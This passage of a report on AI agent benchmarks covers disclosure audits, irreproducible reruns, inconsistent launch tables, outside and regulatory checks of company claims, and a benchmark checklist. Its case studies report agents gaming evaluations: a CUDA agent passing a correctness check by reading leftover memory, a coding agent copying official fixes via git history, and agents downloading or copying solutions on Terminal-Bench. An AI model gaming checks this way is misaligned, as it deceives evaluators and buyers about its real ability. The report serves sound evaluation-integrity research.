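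| Failure breakdown | How many failures of each kind | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Mean | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers got any credit for reporting what its tests cost to run. Seven got half marks for the harness field, because they described the scaffold and tools but did not specify the exact environment. Evaluators usually store an environment as an image, a packaged copy of its software, and refer to it by a tag such as "latest". The image's maintainers can later move that tag to a different version. A digest, a code calculated from the image's contents, always refers to the same version, but no agent paper gave one.

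The individual scores are rough. One auditor went through each paper once, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi accept that a second auditor might change two or three of the marks. The auditor also seems to have scored inconsistently. MBPP got full marks for cost because its paper reports the computing used in training, but SWE-bench got zero even though its paper also reports training time. For two of the agent benchmarks, OSWorld and MLE-bench, the auditor could read only the abstract and the online documentation, so their zeros for cost are weak evidence of what the full papers disclose.

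The harness field raises the agent papers' mean, which would fall from 0.38 to 0.36 without it, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the field lowers it. If we also leave out cost, which the auditor marked unevenly, the agent papers average 0.48 and the static ones 0.71. The gap that remains among these twelve papers is mostly because the agent papers were vaguer about versions, task selection and kinds of failure. Twelve hand-picked papers are not enough to estimate the gap in the literature as a whole.

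A high mark also does not guarantee a sound result, since a team could disclose everything about a test that its model had memorised. A careful team could get 0.2 because it never wrote the details down. The audit covers only the papers that introduced the benchmarks, whereas the ten-point discrepancy that prompted it came from later reports of scores, which nobody has yet audited in this way.

### What happened when researchers reran published agents

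Surveys from 2024 had already found similar gaps. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) checked 24 AI benchmarks against 46 good practices and found that most neither reported statistical significance nor made their results easy to replicate. Kapoor and colleagues (2024) surveyed 17 agent benchmarks and found that only five had a held-out set that suited the generality of their claims. Of the eight that seemed to make claims about a whole domain, such as web browsing, one had a suitable set.

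That count was generous, because a stated plan to build a suitable set was enough. It was also uncertain, because many benchmark papers did not make clear how general their claims were meant to be, so the surveyors had to guess.

Kapoor and colleagues also reran the elaborate HumanEval agents that they had compared with simple retries. For four of the six agents, the published score was higher than all five reruns. If a published score came from an ordinary run of the same set-up, it would beat all five reruns only one time in six, so we would expect this for about one of the six agents. Two of the four published scores beat the best rerun by only 0.1 and 0.3 points, but the other two beat it by 2.9 and 3.6.

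One of the papers had also understated its baseline. It reported a score of 75.0 percent for GPT-4 alone, but GPT-4 averaged 89.6 percent in the reruns. Kapoor and colleagues used a newer version of GPT-4, which could explain part of the difference, but a version from June 2023 still averaged 86.5 percent. The paper's agent, LDB, used GPT-4 to write code and GPT-3.5 to debug it. The debugging added 14.6 points in the published figures and 1.4 points in the reruns.

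Kapoor and colleagues traced irreproducible results to five causes:

1. Benchmark makers supply grading scripts that don't work with every design of agent, so developers write their own.
2. Developers adapt tests that were made for plain language models. Three of HumanEval's 164 problems have no example tests, which these agents need. Two teams dropped the three problems, and a third wrote the missing tests.
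3. Repeats cost too much. With the $4 limit per task that SWE-agent's developers set, one run on the full SWE-bench could cost over $8,000.
4. The environment can interfere. WebArena's copy of a discussion forum limits how often a user may post, so posting tasks that come one after another tend to fail.
5. Without a shared standard, bugs slip in. The developers of LATS, one of the HumanEval agents, graded some answers on only part of the tests, which added about 3 points.

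They hold benchmark makers mainly responsible, since agent developers can't follow a standard that doesn't exist. That seems fair for the first four causes, but less fair when a team drops tasks without disclosing it, as two of the HumanEval teams did.

### How an agent led the WebArena leaderboard

In 2024, the top agent on WebArena was STeP, with a score of 35.8 percent. That was more than twice the score of the best agent in the original WebArena paper and over 10 points above the next-best agent. Much of this lead came from instructions that STeP's developers had written for the kinds of task in the benchmark. For example, several forum tasks require the agent to open a user's profile. STeP's instructions were to add "/user/" and the person's name to the site's address, so it did not have to search the site for the profile.

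A rule based on the format of a forum's web addresses works until the forum changes that format, and it may not work at all on another forum. An agent that relies on dozens of such rules in one task will fail if any of them breaks. WebArena has no held-out websites or tasks, so its leaderboard could not show whether an agent had learned to browse or its developers had tailored it to the benchmark.

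STeP's developers had a legitimate aim: to show how to combine reliable routines for tasks known in advance. A company that automates the same three forms every day might want exactly that. Buyers would be misled only if they read STeP's score as a measure of web browsing in general. Kapoor and colleagues expect STeP to do drastically worse on unfamiliar websites, which is very plausible, though they did not test it.

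STeP's 35.8 percent score had other problems that readers could not have known about from the leaderboard. The developers' log files marked some failed tasks as solved and left out eight of the 812 tasks. However, the forum's posting limit affected 30 of STeP's 129 forum tasks and probably made it fail some of them.

### Attempts that disappear from the score

Some omissions start in the software that evaluators use. Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026), in *Rollout Cards*, inspected 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating models and agents. None of them shows, next to the headline score, how many attempts crashed, hit an error or never ran. In 31 cases the software drops such attempts without a visible count, in 11 it silently folds them into the score, and in 9 it records them somewhere less prominent. (The cases add up to 51 because one repository counts twice.)

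How crashes are counted can affect a score as much as a new model does. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks, solves 45 and crashes on 10. It scores 45 percent if the crashes count as failures, and 50 percent if the software excludes them. Both rules are defensible. Excluding a crash is fairer to the agent if an overloaded machine caused it, but hides a weakness if the agent used up the memory itself.

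Masters and colleagues also regraded saved outputs under different rules. On τ-bench, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swapped ranks when the grader changed. On MLE-bench, which tests machine-learning engineering, the pass rate was 34.2 percent under one definition of a pass and 13.3 percent under another. This 20.9-point gap, the largest in their regrading experiments, reflects less an error than a difference in what the two definitions measure, so readers need to know which one the evaluator used.

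### Few results under the same conditions

Even full disclosure would be less useful if every team ran a different test. Before building the Holistic Agent Leaderboard in 2025, Kapoor and colleagues looked for earlier results on its nine benchmarks. Only two benchmarks had results for four or more of the models they wanted to compare, all run with the same scaffold. Some of those models were only a few months old, which partly explains the gap. Still, most comparisons between models on these benchmarks were also comparisons between scaffolds.

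Product launches vary even more in which benchmarks they report. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) collects the 231 benchmarks that 11 major developers highlighted in 139 model releases during 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2 percent were used by only one developer, and 38.5 percent appeared in only one release. The paper's examples of widely used benchmarks are GPQA Diamond (science questions), LiveCodeBench (programming problems) and AIME 2025 (competition mathematics), none of which tests agents.

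Baack and colleagues argue that companies use benchmarks more to position their products than to measure them. Their counts are consistent with that but don't establish it, because developers also abandon benchmarks that have become too easy, and a company selling a coding agent has good reason to report different tests from one selling a research assistant. Whatever the reason, a buyer comparing two products will often find no benchmark that both companies reported.

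### Four launches in one week

In the first days of September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1, Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash, Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. This time all four companies reported scores on the same benchmark, DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks (not to be confused with the model DeepSWE-preview). *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) lists the announced scores as 75.4 percent for Muse Spark, 74.1 for GPT-6 Astra, 73.7 for Gemini and 67.4 for Fable.

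Meta's lead over OpenAI is only one or two tasks, which is too small to rank Meta first on these scores. A single run that scores 75 percent on 113 tasks has a margin of error of about 8 points either way as a measure of programming ability in general. Epoch AI notes that the benchmark's public leaderboard uses four runs of every agent and includes an interval for the variation between runs. Readers can therefore check how much of a gap on the leaderboard is luck, which is much harder to do with the launch pages.

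Meta's product page, *Muse Spark 1.3*, labels each score with an effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons, but names no scaffold and gives no number of runs or margin of error. Some of this information is in a separate methodology document. According to Tenten's summary of that document, Meta ran its own model with mini-swe-agent and took its rivals' DeepSWE scores from the public leaderboard. TechRepublic's *Meta Says Muse Spark 1.3 Beats GPT-5.6 Sol at Coding* reports that Meta was still holding back the "max" setting, which produced the top scores, for safety testing, so customers could not yet buy the version with those scores.

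OpenAI doesn't name the scaffold for DeepSWE or Terminal-Bench 4.0 in the text or footnotes of *GPT-6 Astra*, or say how many runs each score is based on. It does state that each score is the highest at any effort setting. If two settings are equally good, the higher of their scores partly reflects luck, as the best of several runs would. Readers also can't tell which setting to pay for.

The oddest discrepancies appear when several companies report scores for the same older model. In the table below, the scores reported by OpenAI and Meta come from their own pages, and those reported by Anthropic come from Marie's article.

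| Model and benchmark | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol on AutomationBench | 18.1 | 19.6 | 46.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 on AutomationBench | 26.9 | 26.9 | 50.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 on OSWorld 2.0 | 70.2 | 75.4 | 68.3 |

On AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, Meta reports a score for GPT-5.6 Sol that is more than two and a half times the one Sol's own developer reports. Meta doesn't explain the gap on its page. Marie suspects a difference in the benchmark's version, the scaffold, the tools, the budget or the scoring, any of which could be the cause.

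Muse Spark scores 49.6 on Meta's page and GPT-6 Astra scores 41.4 on OpenAI's, but comparing each with Claude Opus 5, which both companies tested, suggests that GPT-6 Astra is ahead. Muse Spark does slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on Meta's page, while GPT-6 Astra beats it by 14.5 points on OpenAI's. This supports the reversed order only weakly, because a change of set-up can help one model more than another.

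The OSWorld gap is easier to understand. OpenAI used a subset that works offline, and according to its footnotes, Anthropic had modified both the tasks and the grading. OSWorld scores also depend heavily on the scoring rule. On Meta's page, Muse Spark scores 66.9 with partial credit and 32.0 if only complete success counts.

### Footnotes and borrowed scores

OpenAI's footnotes disclose several other changes and show how much a single setting can affect a score. On a test of attacks on recent browser vulnerabilities, GPT-6 Astra scores 39.0 percent in the main table and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 5.5 percent. A footnote attributes Sol's low score to the benchmark's limit of 300 turns and reports that Sol reached 11.5 percent when it hit fewer limits. Using that score reduces Astra's lead from about sevenfold to between three- and fourfold. On FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, Astra received an additional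 instruction to write clean code and avoid needless test files. OpenAI prints the instruction and says it did not tune the wording for the test. For ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar puzzles, a footnote mentions two changed settings without naming them.

Launch tables also mix scores from different sources. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 states that scores for rival models generally come from their developers or public leaderboards, though Anthropic ran some tests itself. Marie argues that OpenAI also borrowed scores, because some of its figures for Claude models match Anthropic's exactly. All three of OpenAI's Claude scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, match. Marie also reports a match on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but it is weaker, because OpenAI's page gives 44.5 and 52.6 where Marie lists 42.0 and 52.3.

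Quoting a published score is fine if the source is clear and the protocol is the same. It may even be fairer than running a rival's model in a scaffold its developer never intended. But a company can test its new model with the latest scaffold and its best settings, then list the result beside an older score that a rival obtained with less care. The table looks like a single experiment, even though the scores come from separate tests run under different conditions.

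The model named beside a score is not always the one that produced it. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that outside testers could not fully evaluate Claude Fable 5 because it refused some prompts and passed others to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. A score listed for Fable 5 could therefore partly reflect answers from Opus 4.8. OpenAI left Fable out of three life-science comparisons because the model refused most of the questions. The scores OpenAI lists for Fable on two other benchmarks, ScreenSpot-Pro and ExploitGym, come from Mythos, the version with fewer safeguards.

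### Costs, good practice and cheap omissions

Agent evaluation is a young field, and some of these gaps have innocent causes. SWE-bench's paper got zero for harness specification partly because it predates most of the scaffolds people now use with it. In the twelve papers, Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements about how the tests were run. Testing is also slow and expensive. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard's attempts cost $40,000, and Kapoor and colleagues found that setting up one benchmark could take someone a week.

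Some developers disclose more. For Anthropic's launch, the software company Vellum reports standard errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work at the command line. Fable's score rose from 24.7 to 52.6 percent between versions 5 and 5.1, a rise too large for luck to explain given those errors. Meta says in *Muse Spark Eval Methodology*, published for an earlier model, that it compared its own results for rival models with those their developers had reported and used whichever was more favourable. For agent benchmarks, it normally used the developers' figures. If anything, this policy favours the rivals. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard also published every log.

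Most of what the twelve papers and the launch pages leave out is information that the people who ran the tests already had, such as the name of the scaffold, the number of attempts, the time limit and the date. The cost of a run is usually on record too, because someone was billed for it. Cost is a good reason to run a benchmark once instead of five times, but not to omit these details.

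## Company claims checked by outsiders and by regulators

When a company leaves out details, its claim is hard to check but not necessarily wrong. In a few cases, outsiders have compared an announcement with the product, code or logs behind it. Regulators and prosecutors can go further by demanding a company's internal records.

### Quick rewards and slow checks

A good benchmark score can help a company raise money and find customers. In *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, Wu (2024) presented a coding agent from the start-up Cognition. The short post gave Devin's score on SWE-bench, mentioned a $21 million funding round and invited companies to hire the agent. Buntz (2026) writes in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* that it is usual for companies to cite benchmark scores in press releases and for investors to use them to justify valuations.

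Checking a company's claim takes much longer than making it. Cognition launched Devin with a waiting list, so most outsiders couldn't try it until it went on general sale nine months later, at $500 a month. The best-known independent trial came out a month after that. A tester has to pay for access, invent suitable tasks and spend weeks on them, usually with nothing to gain from the result. By the time the result is ready, the company may have a newer version and can reply that the test is out of date.

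A company that overstates a score can benefit for months before anyone corrects the score. The incentive to overstate is weaker for products that customers can easily try on their own work, because disappointed customers leave, and stronger for claims aimed at investors, who may never use the product.

### How a claim can go beyond its evidence

Suppose a company sells an agent that completes 40 percent of customers' requests. It could make the agent look much better in any of these ways:

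- It films a success. The video shows that the agent can do the job once, but viewers don't see the failures that came before.
- It publishes the best of several runs, which typically adds a point or two on a benchmark with hundreds of tasks.
- It picks a convenient subset. If 60 percent of requests are simple, and the agent completes 60 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest, the company can advertise 60 percent on "everyday requests".
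- It gives a rival a weak set-up. A competitor that would complete 45 percent of requests with its own scaffold might manage only 25 percent with a bare one.
- It has staff help and doesn't mention it. If workers quietly finish half of the failed requests, customers see a success rate of 70 percent.

A company can do most of these things without publishing a false number. Hidden human help is more serious, because the company credits its software with work that people did.

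### Devin

Wu called Devin the first AI software engineer and "a tireless, skilled teammate". According to the post, Devin resolved 13.86 percent of the SWE-bench issues it attempted, compared with 1.96 percent for the previous best system. Videos showed Devin training a model, fixing open-source software and doing a paid job from Upwork, a freelance marketplace.

Three days later, Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) explained the score. Cognition had tested Devin on 570 issues, a random quarter of the benchmark, and Devin had solved 79. Random selection guards against cherry-picking, and a sample of 570 gives a margin of error of only about 3 percentage points either way. Cognition gave Devin 45 minutes per issue, restored any test files Devin had changed, and deleted the later history of each project so that Devin couldn't copy the fix. Staff also read the successful attempts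 to check that Devin hadn't found the answers online. Cognition published its harness and Devin's code changes.

The comparison with rivals was weaker. The 1.96 percent figure came from Claude 2, which had no tools. It received files chosen by a keyword search and wrote a patch without running any code, whereas Devin could explore the whole project, run tests and correct its mistakes. Cognition acknowledged that the two settings were not strictly comparable. It also reported that the best rival scored 4.80 percent when given exactly the files that needed editing.

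Within weeks, researchers at Princeton, where SWE-bench began, reported that GPT-4 scored about 12 percent with their open-source scaffold, SWE-agent. GPT-4 had scored little more than 1 percent with keyword search. Devin's score was therefore plausible, and most of its lead probably came from comparing an agent with models that had no scaffold.

The demonstrations proved less reliable. In April 2024, Carl Brown, a programmer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, checked the Upwork video step by step. The customer had asked for instructions for running a computer-vision model on a cloud server, and Devin had produced something else. Some of the errors Devin fixed on screen were in code it had written itself.

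In January 2025, Hamel Husain, Isaac Flath and Johno Whitaker of the research company Answer.AI described a month of using Devin. It succeeded on three of their 20 tasks, failed on 14 and had inconclusive results on three. They could not find a pattern to predict which tasks would work. *Agent 04*, notes on a lecture by Sayash Kapoor, illustrates the gap between benchmarks and practical use with an unnamed agent that also completed three of 20 real tasks.

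Devin completed 3 of the 20 tasks, or 15 percent, which is very close to its SWE-bench score. The match is partly luck, since the tasks were different, Devin had changed, and a sample of 20 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 5 to 36 percent. Still, the benchmark score implied that Devin would fail about six tasks in seven, so the trial contradicted the videos and the word "teammate" much more than it contradicted the score.

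Cognition had already conceded in its technical report that the models inside Devin had trained on code from the benchmark's projects, and that rivals had the same problem. It was much less open about the videos. Wu did not say how many Upwork jobs Devin had attempted or how Cognition had chosen the one it showed.

### Sakana AI's CUDA engineer

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent that writes kernels for Nvidia's graphics chips. Import AI (2025) quotes the company's claim that the kernels run up to 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch, the standard software for building AI models.

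The evidence was a paper and a large public collection of kernels. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tested the agent on the 250 tasks in KernelBench. The median speedup over ordinary PyTorch was 1.34 times. The paper's summary gives 1.52 times, which is the median for the 186 tasks on which the agent's kernel was at least as fast as PyTorch. Speedups of 50 times or more appeared on only a few operations, but the announcement, made before anyone had found a fault in the results, emphasised these extremes.

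A Twitter user called main_horse then tested some of the published kernels and found that the agent had got around the correctness check. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists a trick of this kind among common ways to cheat. The evaluation software runs the PyTorch version of a program, which leaves the correct answer in the chip's memory. It then runs the agent's kernel and reads the result. If the software reads from the same stretch of memory, a kernel that does nothing appears to be both correct and extremely fast.

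Sakana had some warning. Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, reports that the company had thrown out some early results because the agent had reused answers from a previous PyTorch run. Lange and colleagues also knew that METR had removed trivial and abnormal tasks from KernelBench, but they kept the full set to compare their results with earlier ones. They say they checked their best kernels on a range of inputs. They could also have checked whether the chip could physically run that fast. *Agent 04* reports that some claimed kernel speedups exceeded the hardware's theoretical limits.

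The company apologised within days, made its harness stricter and promised a revised paper. Its public statement says the exploit worked "in a number of cases", while the revised paper says "a small percentage of cases". A Nikkei Asia report, summarised in Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, quotes Ha as expecting the real improvement to be closer to 10 to 100 percent, which is a speedup of 1.1 to 2 times instead of 10 to 100 times.

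Seven months after the launch, Sakana published a more thorough correction. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer version of the agent on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average speedup was 3.13 times on all the tasks and 1.49 times excluding tasks with known loopholes. Some of the fake speedups were between 50 and 120 times, about the size of the gains in the original announcement. The 1.49 figure is in Ha's range, but it isn't a corrected version of the February result, because the agent was different and the researchers removed tasks instead of rechecking the old kernels.

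### IQuest-Coder-V1

In early January 2026, IQuestLab released a family of open coding models called IQuest-Coder-V1 and reported a score of 81.4 percent on SWE-bench Verified. The largest model has 40 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is small compared with leading commercial models. *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists scores of 80.9 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and 76.3 percent for GPT-5.1, so IQuestLab appeared to have beaten both.

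IQuestLab had also published the agent's logs, and readers soon noticed that the agent often ran "git log", which lists a project's past changes. The test machines still held changes made after each issue, including the official fix. Wang and colleagues report that the agent got roughly a quarter of its correct answers by copying these fixes. An earlier post by the same Berkeley group gives the figure as 24.4 percent of all the agent's attempts. On 500 tasks, that would be 122 attempts, while a quarter of the 407 correct answers would be about 102.

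According to aicybr's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, IQuestLab blamed outdated copies of the test environment, reran the benchmark in the official one and published a corrected score of 76.2 percent. The agent solved only 26 fewer tasks than in the first run. If it had failed all of the roughly 100 tasks on which it had copied, the score would have fallen to about 61 percent. It therefore seems to have solved most of those tasks without copying the second time, although chance could account for a point or two of the difference between the runs.

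The corrected score was still impressive for a model of this size, but it put IQuest-Coder level with Gemini 3 Pro, just behind GPT-5.1 and nearly 5 points behind Claude Opus 4.5. The project's page, IQuestLab's *IQuest-Coder-V1*, gives the corrected score and links to the evaluation software and logs. The technical report from March 2026 gives 76.2 percent without mentioning the earlier figure. Its results table also shows identical scores for two versions of the model on three benchmarks, which looks like a copying mistake.

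Careful testers already knew how to prevent this problem. In 2024, Cognition deleted later project history, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes doing the same and blocking internet access. But the mistake is easy to make. Hamin and Edelman found agents looking up newer code in SWE-bench tests run by their own institution, a government evaluator with no model to sell. IQuestLab could have caught the problem by reading a modest number of its own logs. It released those logs, which makes deliberate deception less likely.

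### Removals from the Terminal-Bench leaderboard

Several companies that sell agents had problems with their submissions to the Terminal-Bench leaderboard in 2026. Each company claimed a score and offered the runs behind it as evidence. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard integrity update* describes what the benchmark's maintainers found and how the companies responded.

OpenBlock's agent, OB-1, had encrypted solutions in its program file. The maintainers removed it from the leaderboard, and OpenBlock apologised publicly. OpenBlock had also changed the time limits in an earlier submission, but said it hadn't known this was against the rules.

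QuantFlow's agent, Pilot, copied each task's test folder onto the test machine during set-up. QuantFlow said this happened by accident when it adapted its internal testing code. The maintainers removed Pilot and invited the company to resubmit it.

ForgeCode's agent begins by writing a file of notes for itself. In several attempts, it downloaded the solution from the internet and put it in the notes. The maintainers rescored those attempts.

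All three agents had access to material they shouldn't have had, but probably for different reasons. An agent can download a solution without its developers knowing, and a badly written set-up script can copy the wrong folder. Encrypted solutions are much harder to explain as an accident, because somebody has to collect the answers and encrypt them. The maintainers list all of these incidents as "instances of cheating", which describes the rule-breaking but not what each company intended.

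### What evidence the law expects

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. Under its 1984 policy on advertising substantiation, a company must have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. Running a successful test after a complaint arrives doesn't satisfy that duty.

How much evidence is reasonable depends on the type of product and claim, the benefit to customers if the claim is true, the harm if it is false, the cost of getting evidence, and what experts in the field would consider adequate. A company must have at least the support its advertisement mentions, so a company that writes "tests prove" must have tests that prove the claim.

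Suppose a company advertises that its agent "resolves 80 percent of support calls". This is an objective claim, whereas many customers would take "a tireless teammate" as ordinary boasting. If the company's only evidence is that the agent handled 16 of 20 scripted calls, the true rate for such calls could be from 58 to 92 percent, and real calls may be harder. The FTC sets no minimum number of tasks or runs, but a specialist could easily argue that this test was inadequate.

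A company could also get into trouble with the FTC for advertising an accurate benchmark score, because the FTC considers the overall impression an advertisement gives to reasonable customers. If a company prints "80 percent on SWE-bench Verified" under the words "fixes your bugs", some buyers may expect the agent to fix 80 percent of their own bugs. The company would need evidence for that broader claim, and a benchmark built from 12 Python projects wouldn't provide much.

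The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company knew its claim was false. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices statements to investors, can bring some cases for carelessness, but its main anti-fraud rule requires intent or recklessness. Prosecutors in a criminal fraud case have to prove intent beyond a reasonable doubt.

### Five legal cases

The documents in the following cases are all complaints, indictments or settlements, and none is a court's verdict on disputed evidence. A complaint or an indictment contains allegations that the authorities still have to prove. A settlement ends a case by agreement, usually without an admission of wrongdoing.

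| Company | Its claim | The authority's position | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoNotPay | Its "robot lawyer" could replace a human one | It had never tested this | FTC settlement, final in February 2025 |
| Workado | Its detector of AI-written text was 98 percent accurate | Accuracy on general text was 53 percent | FTC settlement, final in August 2025 |
| Air AI | Its software could replace sales staff and earn buyers money | The earnings claims and refund promises were deceptive | FTC complaint, August 2025 |
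| Presto Automation | Its voice system removed the need for human order-takers | People helped with the vast majority of orders | SEC settlement, January 2025 |
| Nate | Its software completed online purchases by itself | Contractors completed them by hand | Indictment and SEC complaint against the founder, April 2025 |

DoNotPay sold subscriptions to a service that drafted legal documents and offered advice. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not employed lawyers to check its work. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers and stop claiming without evidence that the service performed as well as a lawyer. *Agent 04* overstates the outcome by describing it as "FTC fines after those claims proved false". DoNotPay settled, so no court ruled on whether its claims were false, and the FTC's main objection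 was that the company had no evidence for them.

Workado's product was a text classifier, not an agent, but its case is the closest of the five to a dispute about a benchmark. The company advertised its detector for all kinds of writing. According to the FTC, the underlying model was trained only on academic writing, and independent testing on general text found an accuracy of 53 percent. Random guessing would score about 50 percent on a test where half the texts are human-written. A high score on one kind of material was no evidence of accuracy on another, just as a web agent's score on familiar sites is weak evidence of how it will perform on unfamiliar ones.

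Air AI sold conversational software, coaching and the right to resell its products, mainly to small businesses. The FTC alleged that the company made deceptive promises about earnings and refunds, and that some buyers lost as much as $250,000. The complaint is mainly about what buyers would earn, and testing the software alone could not have established that.

Presto sold restaurants a system for taking drive-through orders by voice. The SEC found that the company had misled investors about how much human help the system needed, and for a time had not disclosed that another company owned the technology. Presto settled without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC imposed no fine, partly because of Presto's cooperation and poor finances.

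The company Nate offered an app that was supposed to buy goods from any online shop with one tap. Prosecutors charged its founder, Albert Saniger, with securities fraud and wire fraud. They alleged that he raised more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed the purchases, when the automation rate was effectively zero and workers in the Philippines made the purchases by hand.

Most graders used for agents would not detect hidden human work of this kind. A test that checks only whether the right shoes are in the basket, or whether the burger order is correct, would pass whether a person or a program did the work. A customer couldn't tell the difference either. Finding out requires logs, staffing records or a visit to where the work is done, so regulators are better placed than outside researchers to bring such cases.

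### Telling error, selection and fraud apart

An honest error is a false claim that the company believes. Selective reporting uses true statements but leaves out facts that would change how readers understand them. Fraud is deceiving people on purpose, or in some civil cases recklessly, usually to get their money. A single announcement can contain more than one of these. Sakana's faulty speedups look like an honest error, though a careless one. Announcing "10 to 100 times" when the median speedup was 1.34 was selective reporting, and would have been even if every kernel had worked.

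Outsiders can usually show that a claim is wrong, but they can rarely show what the company knew. An innocent explanation is more likely for Sakana, which released its kernels, and IQuestLab, which released its logs, because a company that knew these contained proof of cheating would have had good reason to keep them private. Both also corrected their figures. Repeated mistakes in the same direction, hidden staff or disguised answers make deliberate deception more likely. But fraud is a legal conclusion that depends on evidence of intent, such as internal messages, which a benchmark maintainer doesn't have.

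A regulator's finding doesn't show which of these groups a company belongs to either. The FTC doesn't have to prove intent, so a company can break the law by making an untested claim that it sincerely believes. A company can also mislead readers about a benchmark and never face a case, perhaps because nobody can show that a customer relied on the score.

These cases don't show how often companies exaggerate. People examine claims that are surprising, famous or easy to check, and regulators choose cases they expect to win. Sakana and IQuestLab were easier to catch because they published so much. A company that releases only a number may have made the same mistake without anyone noticing, so counting known scandals would make the more open companies look worse. A rule of thumb such as "a quarter of the score is fake" also has no basis outside the one case it came from.

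### Claims that are too modest

Companies sometimes publish evidence against their own interest. OpenAI showed that its own models had memorised parts of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it had helped create and used to promote those models. Cursor, which sells coding agents, reported that newer agents often look up known fixes instead of working them out, which inflates their scores on popular benchmarks, as gmagazine describes. These disclosures may also serve the companies' interests, but outsiders can check the evidence.

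Scores can also be too low. GPT-4's score on SWE-bench rose from about 1 percent with keyword search to 12 percent with a scaffold. The early figure was a correct measurement of GPT-4 with keyword search, but a poor guide to what people could build with it. When a company's product looks better in a comparison because the rival was tested with a weak set-up, the comparison also understates the rival's ability.

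Cognition's own report also describes a Django test that required the exact wording of an error message, which the agent had no way of knowing. Devin's success rate rose to 23 percent on a sample of 100 issues when Cognition showed it the tests in advance. The tests reveal part of the answer, so this isn't a fair SWE-bench score, but it suggests that some of Devin's failures came from missing information. A programmer who normally writes tests first might get more out of Devin than the official score implied.

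Faulty tasks have the same effect on newer benchmarks. Buchanan and colleagues repaired tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, which raised scores by up to 12 points. They also calculated that 28.8 percent of the tokens in failed attempts on the tasks they changed had gone into work that counts as solvable in the repaired benchmark. A buyer using the old results would have thought the agents less capable and more wasteful than they were.

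Critics make mistakes too. Wang and colleagues cite OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified as showing that incorrect solutions could pass the tests for over half of the sampled tasks. The audit mainly found the opposite problem, which was that tests rejected correct solutions and so made scores too low.

A company that must add expensive safeguards once a model becomes dangerous has an incentive to understate the model's abilities, even though a high score would help it sell an agent. It could get a low score without recording any false results by using a clumsy scaffold, a short time limit or a single attempt per task. None of the cases above shows a company doing this on purpose.

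## Proposed remedies and the evidence that they work

Researchers have proposed remedies for faulty tasks, inconsistent set-ups, high testing costs and missing disclosures. Most of these remedies have been tested no more than once, usually by the people who proposed them, so there is less evidence that they work than that the problems exist.

### A checklist for people who build benchmarks

Zhu and colleagues based the Agentic Benchmark Checklist on the faults they had found, earlier reports of errors, and a review of 17 popular benchmarks. The checklist has 43 items in three parts, and an assessor gives a benchmark one point for each item it satisfies.

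Ten items concern task validity. The benchmark's makers should state which software versions the agent will find, clear everything left over from one task before the next begins, and keep the answers where the agent can't reach them. They should also write a program that solves each task, to prove that the task is possible, and look for odd results in a pilot. Easy tasks that agents keep failing may be impossible, and if agents succeed only on the hard tasks, there may be a shortcut.

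Twenty items concern outcome validity, and which ones apply depends on the grader. A text match should accept different wordings of the right answer. If that answer is 417, it should reject "not 417" and a long list of guesses that includes 417. A grader that inspects a database should accept every state a successful agent could leave and also check the records the agent had no reason to change. Benchmark makers who use a model as a judge should have evidence that it agrees with people.

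The other 13 items concern reporting, such as releasing the harness, estimating how much known faults change the scores, and comparing agents with simple baselines. None of the ten benchmarks that Zhu and colleagues assessed satisfied all 13. An agent that does nothing makes a good baseline, as τ-bench's airline tasks showed.

Zhu and colleagues report that applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, in which agents attack websites with known security holes, reduced the overestimation of agents' performance by 33 percentage points, which cybersecurity experts confirmed. Most of the reduction came from fixing one fault in the grader, which had inflated scores by 32.5 points. In a time-based SQL injection, the attacker makes a database pause if a guess about its contents is right, and learns the answer from the delay. CVE-Bench counted the attack as successful if the pause command appeared in the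 database's log. But the command appears there even if the database never carries it out, so agents could pass without a working attack.

The researchers found the other fault by running mock attempts. Agents always passed one kind of attack, which was to trick a website into contacting a forbidden server. It turned out that an agent could contact the server itself, because both were on the same internal network. Blocking this lowered success rates by 10 points. (The two reductions add up to more than 33, presumably because some attempts could have passed through either gap.)

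The review of CVE-Bench is good evidence that a review guided by the checklist can find large faults. It is weaker evidence that the checklist would work for other teams, because several people who wrote the checklist had also built CVE-Bench and knew it well. The review also wasn't compared with a careful one that didn't use the checklist. A benchmark can get a high mark it doesn't deserve, as SWE-bench Verified did for task validity.

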